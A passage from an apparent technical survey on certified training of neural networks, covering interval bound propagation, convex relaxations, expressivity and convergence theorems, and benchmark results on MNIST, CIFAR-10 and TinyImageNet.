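a ramp that is 0 up to x = r and 1 from x = 2 − r. The network 1 − 2S(x) − 2S(−x) equals 1 on [−r, r] and −1 within r of the other two points, and IBP finds these values exactly. The price is a steeper function: its slope between the points is 1/(1 − r), which is 10 for r = 0.9 and 100 for r = 0.99.

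The theorem by Mirman and colleagues rules out only a network that IBP can certify at every radius up to the limit. Benchmarks test one fixed radius, so the theorem does not by itself explain poor results at, say, 8/255. Yet they present it as explaining the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy.

Their theorem for networks with one hidden layer applies at a fixed radius. It concerns a row of points 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, IBP cannot certify radius α for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. This threshold is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. Once a neuron in such a network becomes active, it stays active along the rest of the line, so each change of direction needs another neuron to offset the earlier ones. The true slopes cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values, so its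 error grows along the row. One hidden layer is enough for true robustness on any such dataset, and a second removes the limit on certified robustness because ramps like S can be constant around every point.

### Which functions allow exact bounds

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, allow exact bounds under tighter relaxations. A function qualifies if some network equals it everywhere and the relaxation returns that network's exact minimum and maximum on every box.

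A single-neuron relaxation bounds each ReLU separately, and the triangle relaxation is the tightest of these. DeepPoly, which takes less computation, keeps the triangle's upper edge but only one of its two lower edges. A multi-neuron relaxation places joint constraints on several neurons. The table shows whether every function in a class has a network with exact bounds.

| Relaxation | Inputs | All piecewise linear | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
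|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | one | no | yes | no | yes |
| DeepPoly | one | open in 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle | one | open in 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-neuron | one | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Any single-neuron relaxation | two or more | no | no | no | no |

IBP handles increasing functions of one input because they are sums of rising ramps, which all reach their lowest values at the same end of an interval. It fails on |x|, which is convex but takes the same value at x and −x. The triangle relaxation handles convex functions because each is a straight line plus ReLUs with positive weights, and the relaxation errors of such terms do not compound. It is exact whether each ReLU is active to the left or right of its bend, so a convex function with ten bends has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks of this form on which the relaxation is exact. DeepPoly with the lower edge z ≥ 0 is exact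 for only one of them.

With two inputs, single-neuron relaxations fail even on max(x, y), which is monotone and convex. The usual network computes it as y + ReLU(x − y). On the square [0, 1]², x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the upper edge of the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU by (x − y + 1)/2. This bounds the output by (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

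No other ReLU network avoids the problem. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Somewhere on the diagonal x = y there must be a small square in which every ReLU either keeps its phase or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside this square, Baader and colleagues show, one can collapse the layers step by step into a single expression,

b + w₁x + w₂y + α ReLU(x − y),

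without loosening the triangle bounds. After shifting and rescaling the square to [0, 1]², agreement with max forces b = 0, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and α = 1. This is the usual network again, with its bound of 3/2, so extra depth and width cannot give exact bounds.

The unavoidable error may be small, however, because it is s/2 on a square of side s, and the argument guarantees it only for some square, which may be tiny. The triangle relaxation is tighter than IBP, so the approximation theorem also gives a network close to max with nearly exact triangle bounds.

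### Multi-neuron relaxations

Joint constraints can remove such errors. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], which is always 0, the triangle relaxation returns [−1/2, 1/2]. A joint relaxation constrains the two neurons to be equal, so it returns 0. For the max network on [0, 1]², a joint relaxation includes the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because x and y are at most 1. Adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1.

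Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether a strong enough multi-neuron relaxation is always exact. They studied P₁, the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation. P₁ considers all the neurons in a layer together and takes the convex hull of the layer's input-output pairs, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. Its constraints link only adjacent layers. P₁ takes too much computation for large networks, but any limit on its precision also applies to every looser layer-by-layer relaxation.

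Their example has two inputs, each in [−1, 1], and a first layer that computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network uses four more ReLUs to compute

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

Before the ReLUs, the two values add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. When both are positive, (u₁, u₂) lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When only one is positive, its output can reach 2 and the other output is 0. The reachable set is thus the triangle plus two segments along the axes, which end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). In the triangle, f equals 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On the segments, one of the two terms of f equals 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

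The input (−1, −1) produces (2, 0), and (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). A convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces. At that point f = 0, so P₁ returns a lower bound of at most 0 and cannot prove, for example, that f is always above 0.5. Later layers cannot remove the false point, because their constraints only describe what happens to each value of (u₁, u₂) that the earlier constraints allow and do not refer back to x.

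Mao and colleagues proved that for any convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, and any T, some network has a P₁ lower bound at least T below its true minimum. This gap depends on the scale of the output, since multiplying the output by a constant multiplies the error. They also proved that the interval returned by P₁ can be wider than the true range by any chosen factor, and this ratio does not depend on scale.

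A relaxation can also constrain several consecutive layers jointly. It is exact if it covers all layers of a network at once, but if it covers only a fixed fraction of them, even 90%, its error can again be arbitrarily large. The proof takes a bad network and inserts layers that copy their input between its two halves, until no joint constraint spans both. For a fraction of 90% and a bad network of six layers, the formula in the proof adds 64 copying layers. A joint constraint then covers 63 of the 70 layers, too few to link the two halves. The error can also be arbitrarily large when the relaxation covers any fixed number of layers, and the result on absolute error extends to sigmoid and tanh networks. Mao and colleagues call this the "universal convex barrier" and checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The padded network is artificial, since a verifier could delete the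 copying layers. The theorem shows that no fixed relaxation of this kind is complete, but it does not estimate the error on trained networks.

### Two ways to restore exactness

One remedy is to rewrite the network without changing its function on the chosen inputs. Let a and b be the exact minimum and maximum of f on an input set X. Mao and colleagues append a few neurons that compute

a + ReLU(f − a) − ReLU(f − b).

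This equals f on X, because f never leaves [a, b] there. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and b − a, and P₁ includes this as a joint constraint. P₁ therefore returns exactly [a, b], however loose its bounds on f were. The rewriting needs only two ReLUs per output, but constructing it requires a and b, which are the answer to the verification problem, so it shows that a suitable network exists but does not provide a way to verify f.

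Mao and colleagues present this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, which cannot give exact bounds for max. The two results use different standards, however. The negative result for max demands exact bounds on every box, whereas the rewriting covers one input set chosen in advance. By that weaker standard, IBP can also be exact. The network

b − ReLU(b − a − ReLU(f − a))

equals f on X too, and its interval bounds are exactly [a, b] for any sound initial bounds on f. The max network above is better evidence for joint constraints, because it achieves exact bounds without knowing the answer beforehand.

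The other remedy is to partition the input set. P₁ is exact on a piece if the piece and its image after every layer are convex polytopes. Splitting on whether each ReLU is active or inactive always produces such pieces eventually. In the example on [−1, 1]², splitting on the two ReLUs of the first layer gives four cases. The minimum is 2 when both are inactive and 1 in each of the other cases, and the smallest of these values, 1, is the true minimum.

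Branch and bound already works this way, usually with single-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues proved that P₁ never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation in the worst case, if both methods must continue until exactness is guaranteed. For the maximum of d inputs, a single-neuron method needs 2^(d−1) pieces, or 524,288 for d = 20, while P₁ needs one. Practical verifiers can stop as soon as the bounds prove the property, so the difference in practice may be smaller. Each piece also takes more computation with joint constraints, and Mao and colleagues leave the design of a practical algorithm to future work.

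### What follows for training

The positive theorems mean that the looseness of IBP does not by itself keep certified accuracy below what a robust classifier could achieve. Baader and colleagues (2019) conclude that when certified training falls short of that level, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed to find the right weights. Limited training data could also be the cause, since their theorem starts from a known function rather than a sample.

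None of these results shows that gradient descent will find a certifiable network. The 2019 construction is in effect a large lookup table, which training would not produce. The hardness theorem of Wang and colleagues also rules out a general method for quickly converting a trained network that is accurate and robust into a certifiable one. Certified training can avoid this obstacle because it does not have to preserve a given function. It can learn a different function that also fits the data and is easier to certify.

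Most of the negative theorems rule out exact bounds on every box or at every radius, whereas a robustness proof needs only a positive margin on one perturbation set per input. The theorems could still matter for networks of realistic size if a certifiable network needs many more neurons than an ordinary network computing the same function, but they do not establish how many more it needs for real image data.

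Baader and colleagues (2023) suggest that training with tighter relaxations could give better networks, because more networks of the same size would have tight bounds. Mao and colleagues suggest the same for multi-neuron relaxations. Neither paper trains networks to test this. The leading methods in 2023 all relied on IBP, the loosest relaxation in the table, and earlier experiments had found that tighter relaxations made the training problem harder to optimise.

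## Why loose bounds often train better than tight ones

Networks trained with the loose bounds of IBP often reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter bounds, even though tighter relaxations usually prove more predictions robust on a fixed network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) investigated the cause in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. The question still matters because IBP remains at the core of all recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

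### The paradox of certified training

If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, it certifies at least as many of any given network's predictions. The highest certified accuracy achievable under the tighter relaxation is therefore at least as high as under the looser one. If training with the tighter relaxation gives a worse result, better weights existed and training did not find them.

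Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The five were IBP, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and two hybrids, hBox and CROWN-IBP (R). hBox bounds unstable ReLUs by intervals, as IBP does, but tracks affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly, so it is provably tighter than IBP. CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for the hidden layers and DeepPoly for the final bounds. The tightness score in the table is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, measured on one ordinarily trained MNIST network.

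| Training relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST, radius 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

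IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. CROWN-IBP (R) beat it by 0.7 points in the sixth, a fully connected network on pictures of clothing.

### Discontinuity and sensitivity

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which describes only how the loss changes under very small changes to the weights and does not capture jumps. DeepPoly produces jumps because its lower edge for an unstable ReLU is z ≥ 0 if −l ≥ u and switches to z ≥ v otherwise.

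DeepPoly's lower bound can jump as the weights change. An example is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the weight to be trained. For w between −1 and 0, DeepPoly bounds the ReLU below by zero and returns 1, which is exact. For w between 0 and 1, it bounds the ReLU below by x + w and returns w. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and its gradient points towards larger w, although decreasing w to just below zero would raise the bound to 1. IBP returns the exact value, 1, over the whole range. hBox bounds jump in a different place, when a neuron becomes stable and its exact expression replaces the interval. IBP and Fast-Lin bounds are always continuous in the weights.

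Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds become as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and wrote the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. Under IBP and hBox the bounds are piecewise linear. Fast-Lin and DeepPoly multiply by the slope u/(u − l), which itself depends on the weights, so the degree can grow at every layer. For M neurons per layer and B blocks of one ReLU layer and one affine layer after the third layer, it can reach

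2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹.

With five affine layers of 100 neurons, B is 3 and this limit is 5.4 billion. In practice, the bounds may be much simpler than this, but plots for a trained MNIST network showed both the jumps and the strong curvature.

Only IBP has both favourable properties, which fits the results. But five relaxations that differ in several ways at once are too few to separate the effects. A more controlled experiment made IBP deliberately looser by widening the interval before each ReLU. The continuous version widened it by a constant, and the others widened it by an amount that jumped as the bounds changed, with the number of jumps varied between them. With the widening parameter set to 1, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81.8% with the fewest jumps, 57.0% with the most, and 80.0% for the continuous version, which was the loosest. A few jumps therefore reduced accuracy less than the extra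 looseness did, but many jumps reduced it much more. When the widening was tiny, the number of jumps made no difference.

Jovanović and colleagues modified the tighter relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but these changes often made another property worse, and no variant beat IBP.

### Propagation tightness

Such loose bounds can eventually certify robustness because IBP training itself tightens them, as Gowal and colleagues had observed, and not because they are easy to optimise. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect and studied its drawbacks.

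They started with deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices without ReLUs in between. For two matrices, and input intervals of half-width ε, the half-widths of the output intervals are

true radius = |W₂W₁| **1** ε and IBP radius = |W₂| |W₁| **1** ε,

where the bars take the absolute value of each entry and **1** is a vector of ones. Propagation tightness τ is the true radius divided by the IBP radius. It equals 1 when IBP is exact.

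Let W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and W₂ = [1, 1]. The product W₂W₁ is [2, 0], so the network computes 2x₁ and the true radius is 2ε. IBP takes the absolute values of the weights before multiplying, so the two paths from x₂ add instead of cancelling. The result is [2, 2], which gives a radius of 4ε and τ = 1/2.

If every entry of W₁ is 1, the network computes 2x₁ + 2x₂, both radii are 4ε, and τ = 1. The bounds are tight, but the network is less robust than the original because its output can change twice as much. With W₁ = [[1, 0], [1, 0]], the network computes 2x₁ again and both radii are 2ε, so its bounds are tight and it is as robust as the original. The ordinary training loss is the same for these two networks because they compute the same function, but IBP training penalises the original network's larger interval.

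IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network if and only if, for each pair of input and output, all paths through the hidden layer have the same sign. This restricts what the network can compute. Suppose a network has two inputs, two outputs and no zero weights. Each hidden neuron then lies on four paths, one for each pair, and the signs of these paths multiply to +1 because each weight appears in two of them. When IBP is exact, the entries of the network's overall matrix have the same signs as these paths, so any three of the signs determine the fourth. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

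Random weights are far from this condition. Positive and negative paths mostly cancel, so the true radius grows with the square root of the hidden width, while the IBP radius grows with the width. With 500 hidden neurons, τ is about 0.056, and it shrinks exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step that reduces the part of the IBP loss due to perturbations does not reduce τ. One condition is that weight changes affect the true matrix much less, in relative terms, than IBP's matrix. The theorem relies heavily on this assumption, so the measurements are stronger evidence.

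For ReLU networks, τ was measured for very small boxes around each input, where no neuron changes phase. On a small MNIST network, this measurement was within 0.5% of the exact value at radii up to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, IBP training at larger radii raised τ to as much as 0.98, while training on PGD attacks hardly changed it. At radius 2/255, a four-layer network had τ = 0.001 and 81.2% clean accuracy after PGD training, compared with τ = 0.803 and 63.0% after IBP training. At 8/255, IBP training raised τ to 0.977 and clean accuracy fell to 42.2%.

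The loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in provability. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, training for high tightness lowered even certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), but raised it at radii of 0.01 and above.

### When IBP training provably converges

The survey by Li and colleagues counted the convergence of IBP training among the known results. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved it for a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

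f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ · x),

that separates two classes. The theorem assumes that:

- the output weights aᵣ are random signs that stay fixed, and training changes only the weights wᵣ, which start as standard Gaussian vectors;
- training minimises the logistic loss on the IBP bounds by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps;
- input values lie between ε and 1, every input has at least some minimum length, and no perturbation can make two training inputs parallel;
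- ε is small enough and m is large enough.

With probability at least 1 − δ, training then reaches zero certified error, meaning IBP proves that all n training predictions are correct and robust.

The proof tracks the lower bound on each example's margin. A matrix H describes how a weight change that helps one example affects the others. If the hidden layer is wide, each neuron's weights barely move, so H stays close to its initial value. As long as H's smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant, the loss falls exponentially.

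Perturbations add a difficulty that ordinary training does not have. The initial IBP loss contains a term that grows with ε√m, so a wider network also starts with a larger loss. The final inequality in the proof requires

√m > C₁ d^1.5 n⁴ / (C₂ δ²λ₀² − C₃ ε d^2.5 n⁴),

where d is the number of input values, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected initial H, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ do not depend on n, m or ε. (The printed theorem has slightly different exponents and a plus sign in the denominator, which do not match this inequality.) If ε is too large, the denominator is not positive and no width is enough. Ignoring constants and setting δλ₀ = 1, 1,000 images with 784 pixels would require ε below about 6 × 10⁻²⁰, whereas MNIST benchmarks use 0.1 and 0.3.

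Wang and colleagues also trained such networks to tell handwritten twos from fives. At ε = 0.04, the certified training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, and at larger radii some networks did no better than guessing. These runs kept ε fixed, whereas practical methods increase it gradually from zero. The theorem shows that IBP training can succeed in principle, but it does not compare IBP with tighter relaxations or cover accuracy on new inputs.

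### Mixing certified and adversarial losses

Newer methods keep IBP's well-behaved loss but constrain the weights less. Let L(x, y) be the ordinary loss, L_IBP(x, ε, y) the loss computed from IBP bounds over B(x, ε), and x_adv a point in B(x, ε) found by an attack.

SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions", applies IBP to a smaller box. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and find x_adv with PGD. They then move it, if necessary, to the nearest point x_λ at which a box of radius λε fits inside the original region. The loss is

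L_SABR = L_IBP(x_λ, λε, y).

Training on a box λ times as wide as the perturbation region is IBP training when λ = 1 and becomes adversarial training as λ approaches 0. For a CIFAR-10 image and λ = 0.1, the box fills only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the region's volume. Because the loss covers only this box, it is not a sound bound for the whole region, and a verifier must check the full region after training.

Shrinking the box by a factor of ten usually shrinks the output interval by a factor of more than ten. In trained networks, most ReLUs are inactive and block small perturbations, but a larger box makes more of them unstable and lets more of the perturbation through. Müller and colleagues proved that the average interval after a ReLU layer grows faster than linearly when negative inputs are more common than positive ones. SABR keeps most of the stability that verifiers need. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255,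 3.7% of neurons were unstable under IBP bounds after SABR training, compared with 1.2% after IBP training and 65.5% after PGD training.

MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, uses a weighted sum. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define it as

L_MTL = (1 − α) L(x_adv, y) + α L_IBP(x, ε, y).

Even a small weight α on the IBP loss can matter, because the IBP loss is often very large. For example, if the adversarial loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 20, α = 0.01 gives a weighted average of 0.695. On CIFAR-10, the best compromise between clean and certified accuracy lay between α = 0.001 and 0.01 at radius 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if one parameter moves it continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. SABR also fits this definition, and several expressive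 losses performed similarly after careful tuning.

These methods depend on using a stronger verifier after training. When Müller and colleagues reduced λ from 1, which shrinks the propagated box of size λε, the certified accuracy measured by IBP quickly fell. The certified accuracy measured by branch and bound first rose, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only once they were too hard to verify. A network can therefore be certified without high propagation tightness, τ. Mao and colleagues found that τ depends much more on λε than on ε.

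The success of these losses seems to depend on how strongly they push the network towards provability, rather than on whether they estimate the true worst-case loss more accurately than IBP does. De Palma and colleagues checked the accuracy of the estimates on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per rival class to approximate the worst-case loss. The most accurate estimates did not give the best networks. Overestimates did better at a radius of 2/255, and underestimates did better at 8/255. The right strength depends on the radius and the final verifier.

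### Gaussian loss smoothing

If jumps and sensitivity are what spoil tight relaxations, smoothing the loss should make them trainable. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss L(θ) of a network with weights θ by its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + z)], where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

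This method adds noise to the weights during training, whereas randomized smoothing adds it to the input. The average of the loss L over this noise is continuous and differentiable even where L jumps, provided L does not grow too fast. The noise scale σ must be large enough to remove the bad local minima but small enough to keep the useful ones.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, but two methods approximate it. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) evaluates the loss at pairs of weights θ + z and θ − z and estimates the gradient from the differences, so it detects jumps. RGS (randomized gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradients at a few perturbed points, two in these experiments. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE but can miss jumps, because the gradients on either side of a jump don't reflect it.

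The first experiment used a three-layer convolutional network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights. The same branch-and-bound verifier certified every trained version. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
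| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, DeepPoly beat IBP in every setting, as the explanation predicts, but this is partly because IBP got worse. PGPE with 256 samples explores only 128 directions in weight space at a time, and its runs started from adversarially trained networks, while the ordinary runs used an initialisation designed for IBP. The clearest support for the explanation is that DeepPoly itself gained 7.6 points on MNIST at radius 0.3. On an even smaller network, with 1,100 weights, PGPE raised DeepPoly from 68.5% to 85.0% at radius 0.1, above the 82.5% from ordinary IBP training.

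RGS made it possible to train larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network with 1.25 million weights reached 59.3% certified accuracy with DeepPoly and RGS, against 56.4% with MTL-IBP. But training a smaller five-layer network with DeepPoly and RGS took 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 for all 160 epochs, while IBP took one hour on a single L4 GPU and MTL-IBP about three. Balauca and colleagues estimated that PGPE would take 48 GPU-hours per epoch. RGS only doubles the computation DeepPoly needs, so most of the computation comes from the tight bounds themselves. Balauca and colleagues could not train the seven-layer network that leading methods use.

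### Small and large perturbations

The paradox depends strongly on the radius. In the same experiments at a radius of 2/255, the smaller five-layer network, trained with ordinary gradients, reached 45.4% certified accuracy with IBP and 53.2% with DeepPoly. RGS raised the DeepPoly result only to 54.9%. At this radius, discontinuity and sensitivity did not cancel the tighter relaxation's advantage, even without smoothing.

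*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse et al., 2023) reports a similar exception. It compares four certified training methods by clean accuracy and accuracy under strong attacks, not by certified accuracy. The tightest method, which is based on the same relaxation as Fast-Lin, did best on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 and ℓ2 radius 36/255, and on MNIST for ℓ2 perturbations.

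At large radii, smoothing has not removed IBP's advantage. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smaller five-layer network reached 29.1% with IBP and 25.3% with DeepPoly and RGS. DeepPoly training with RGS reached 29.3% when it started from the IBP-trained weights. Good weights for DeepPoly therefore exist near the IBP-trained weights, but DeepPoly training from an ordinary start did not reach them.

Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations make so many neurons unstable that verification needs the strong regularization IBP imposes on the weights. If so, looseness itself helps at large radii, apart from making the loss smoother. No experiment has yet separated these two effects on networks of the size that leading methods use. Researchers also do not know whether continuity, smoothness and sensitivity are the only properties that matter, and no theorem predicts the radius at which loose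 bounds begin to train better than tight ones.

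## How much accuracy certified training achieves, and what limits it

Since 2022, training with bound propagation has greatly raised certified accuracy at small perturbation radii but barely raised it at larger ones. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) notes that the best certified accuracy in the survey's benchmark on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 was 51%. The best networks now exceed 65%. At 8/255, an improved version of IBP from 2021 reached 34.97%, and the best network trained with bound propagation now reaches 35.84%, still below the 40.06% that Li and colleagues reported in 2022 as the best result for any method.

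### The best current results

Most studies use CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, and test it on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The table lists some of the strongest results. Those for SABR and MTL-IBP come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). The other two methods, AD-CERT (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*) and CC-Dist (*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*), also learn from a second network, the teacher.

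| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% |
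| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% |

With ordinary training, CNN7 reaches a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. Differences of half a point in the table mean little, because the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 points when Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, and because the studies used different verifiers and time limits.

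### How much of the progress came from tuning

Papers on new methods often copied the results of older methods from earlier publications, which had used different verifiers and less tuning. Mao and colleagues therefore retrained the main methods in one code library, CTBench, and checked all networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier. The newer methods among them were SABR, MTL-IBP, TAPS and STAPS. TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and attacks to the rest, and STAPS combines this with SABR's small boxes.

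They tuned every method systematically and strengthened a penalty on large weights until training and validation results roughly matched. They also corrected errors in batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values by their mean and spread over a batch of images. Some earlier code used different means and spreads for the clean loss and the robust loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks.

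Nearly all the methods improved. IBP gained more certified accuracy than the newer methods in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where STAPS gained slightly more. The table shows by how many percentage points the best newer method led IBP in certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Lead in earlier publications | Lead in CTBench |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
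| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The newer methods' lead over IBP shrank by about 70% on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but by only a fifth on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and hardly at all on TinyImageNet. The newer methods also kept an advantage in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP reached 54.28% and IBP 48.51%.

Certified training methods tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, six methods each failed on about 620 of the 10,000 test images, and all six failed on the same 452. If their failures were independent, there would be practically no such images. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder, and that training might work better if it started with easy ones. But all six networks had the same architecture and training data, so the overlap could also reflect a shared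 weakness.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons on clean images than IBP, yet they had higher clean and certified accuracy. Earlier work had treated IBP's tendency to switch neurons off as harmful. At radius 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active than IBP, which may be one reason why their results there are so similar.

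Mao and colleagues also tested the MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption absent from training. They measured the ratio of accuracy on corrupted images to accuracy on clean ones. Certified training generally did better than ordinary training, but it did worse on changes in brightness. It did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with an added stripe. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, certified training lowers clean accuracy so much that a network can score well on the ratio and still classify fewer corrupted images correctly than an ordinary network.

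### Comparing methods over the whole trade-off

Most methods can give up some clean accuracy for certified accuracy or the reverse, so comparing them by a single pair of accuracies can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results for which it cannot improve either accuracy without lowering the other.

The search for these fronts covered settings such as the learning rate, the training radius, the strength of the attacks and each method's own mixing weight. A statistical model fitted to earlier trials predicted both accuracies for new settings, and the next trial used the settings expected to extend the front the most. Each method had 300 trials per benchmark. Fast incomplete verifiers estimated certified accuracy during the search, and α,β-CROWN then checked the best networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. This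 shortcut may miss some good settings. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the fast and final results was only 0.33.

The search improved the older methods considerably. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy rose from the originally published 71.52% to 76.78%, and its certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 59.86%. One reason was that training shifted gradually from the clean loss to the certified loss, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary.

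SABR was strongest at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, SABR reached 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy, compared with 39.75% and 30.67% for MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's clean accuracy was about two points higher, but MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy, 64.54%, was only 0.1 points above SABR's.

At 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contributed to the combined front. IBP reached 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, and SABR reached 54.93% and 34.96%. SABR's clean accuracy was about two points higher than IBP's, while MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in CTBench was nearly six points. On MNIST at radius 0.3, well-tuned IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy, which matches AD-CERT's 93.98%.

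These figures probably overestimate performance on new images, because researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. If those networks trained on only the remaining images, part of the drop comes from less training data.

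### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiable ones, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Two studies from 2026 use such a network as a teacher for a certifiable "student" with the same architecture, a technique called distillation.

AD-CERT trains the student to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image, P_s(x_adv), as the teacher gives on the clean image, P_t(x). It combines this with the IBP loss:

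L = (1 − α) KL(P_t(x) ‖ P_s(x_adv)) + α L_IBP(x, ε, y).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The usual adversarial loss keeps decreasing as the margin between the correct class and the others grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for that margin. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the target margin between their scores is ln 8, or about 2.1.

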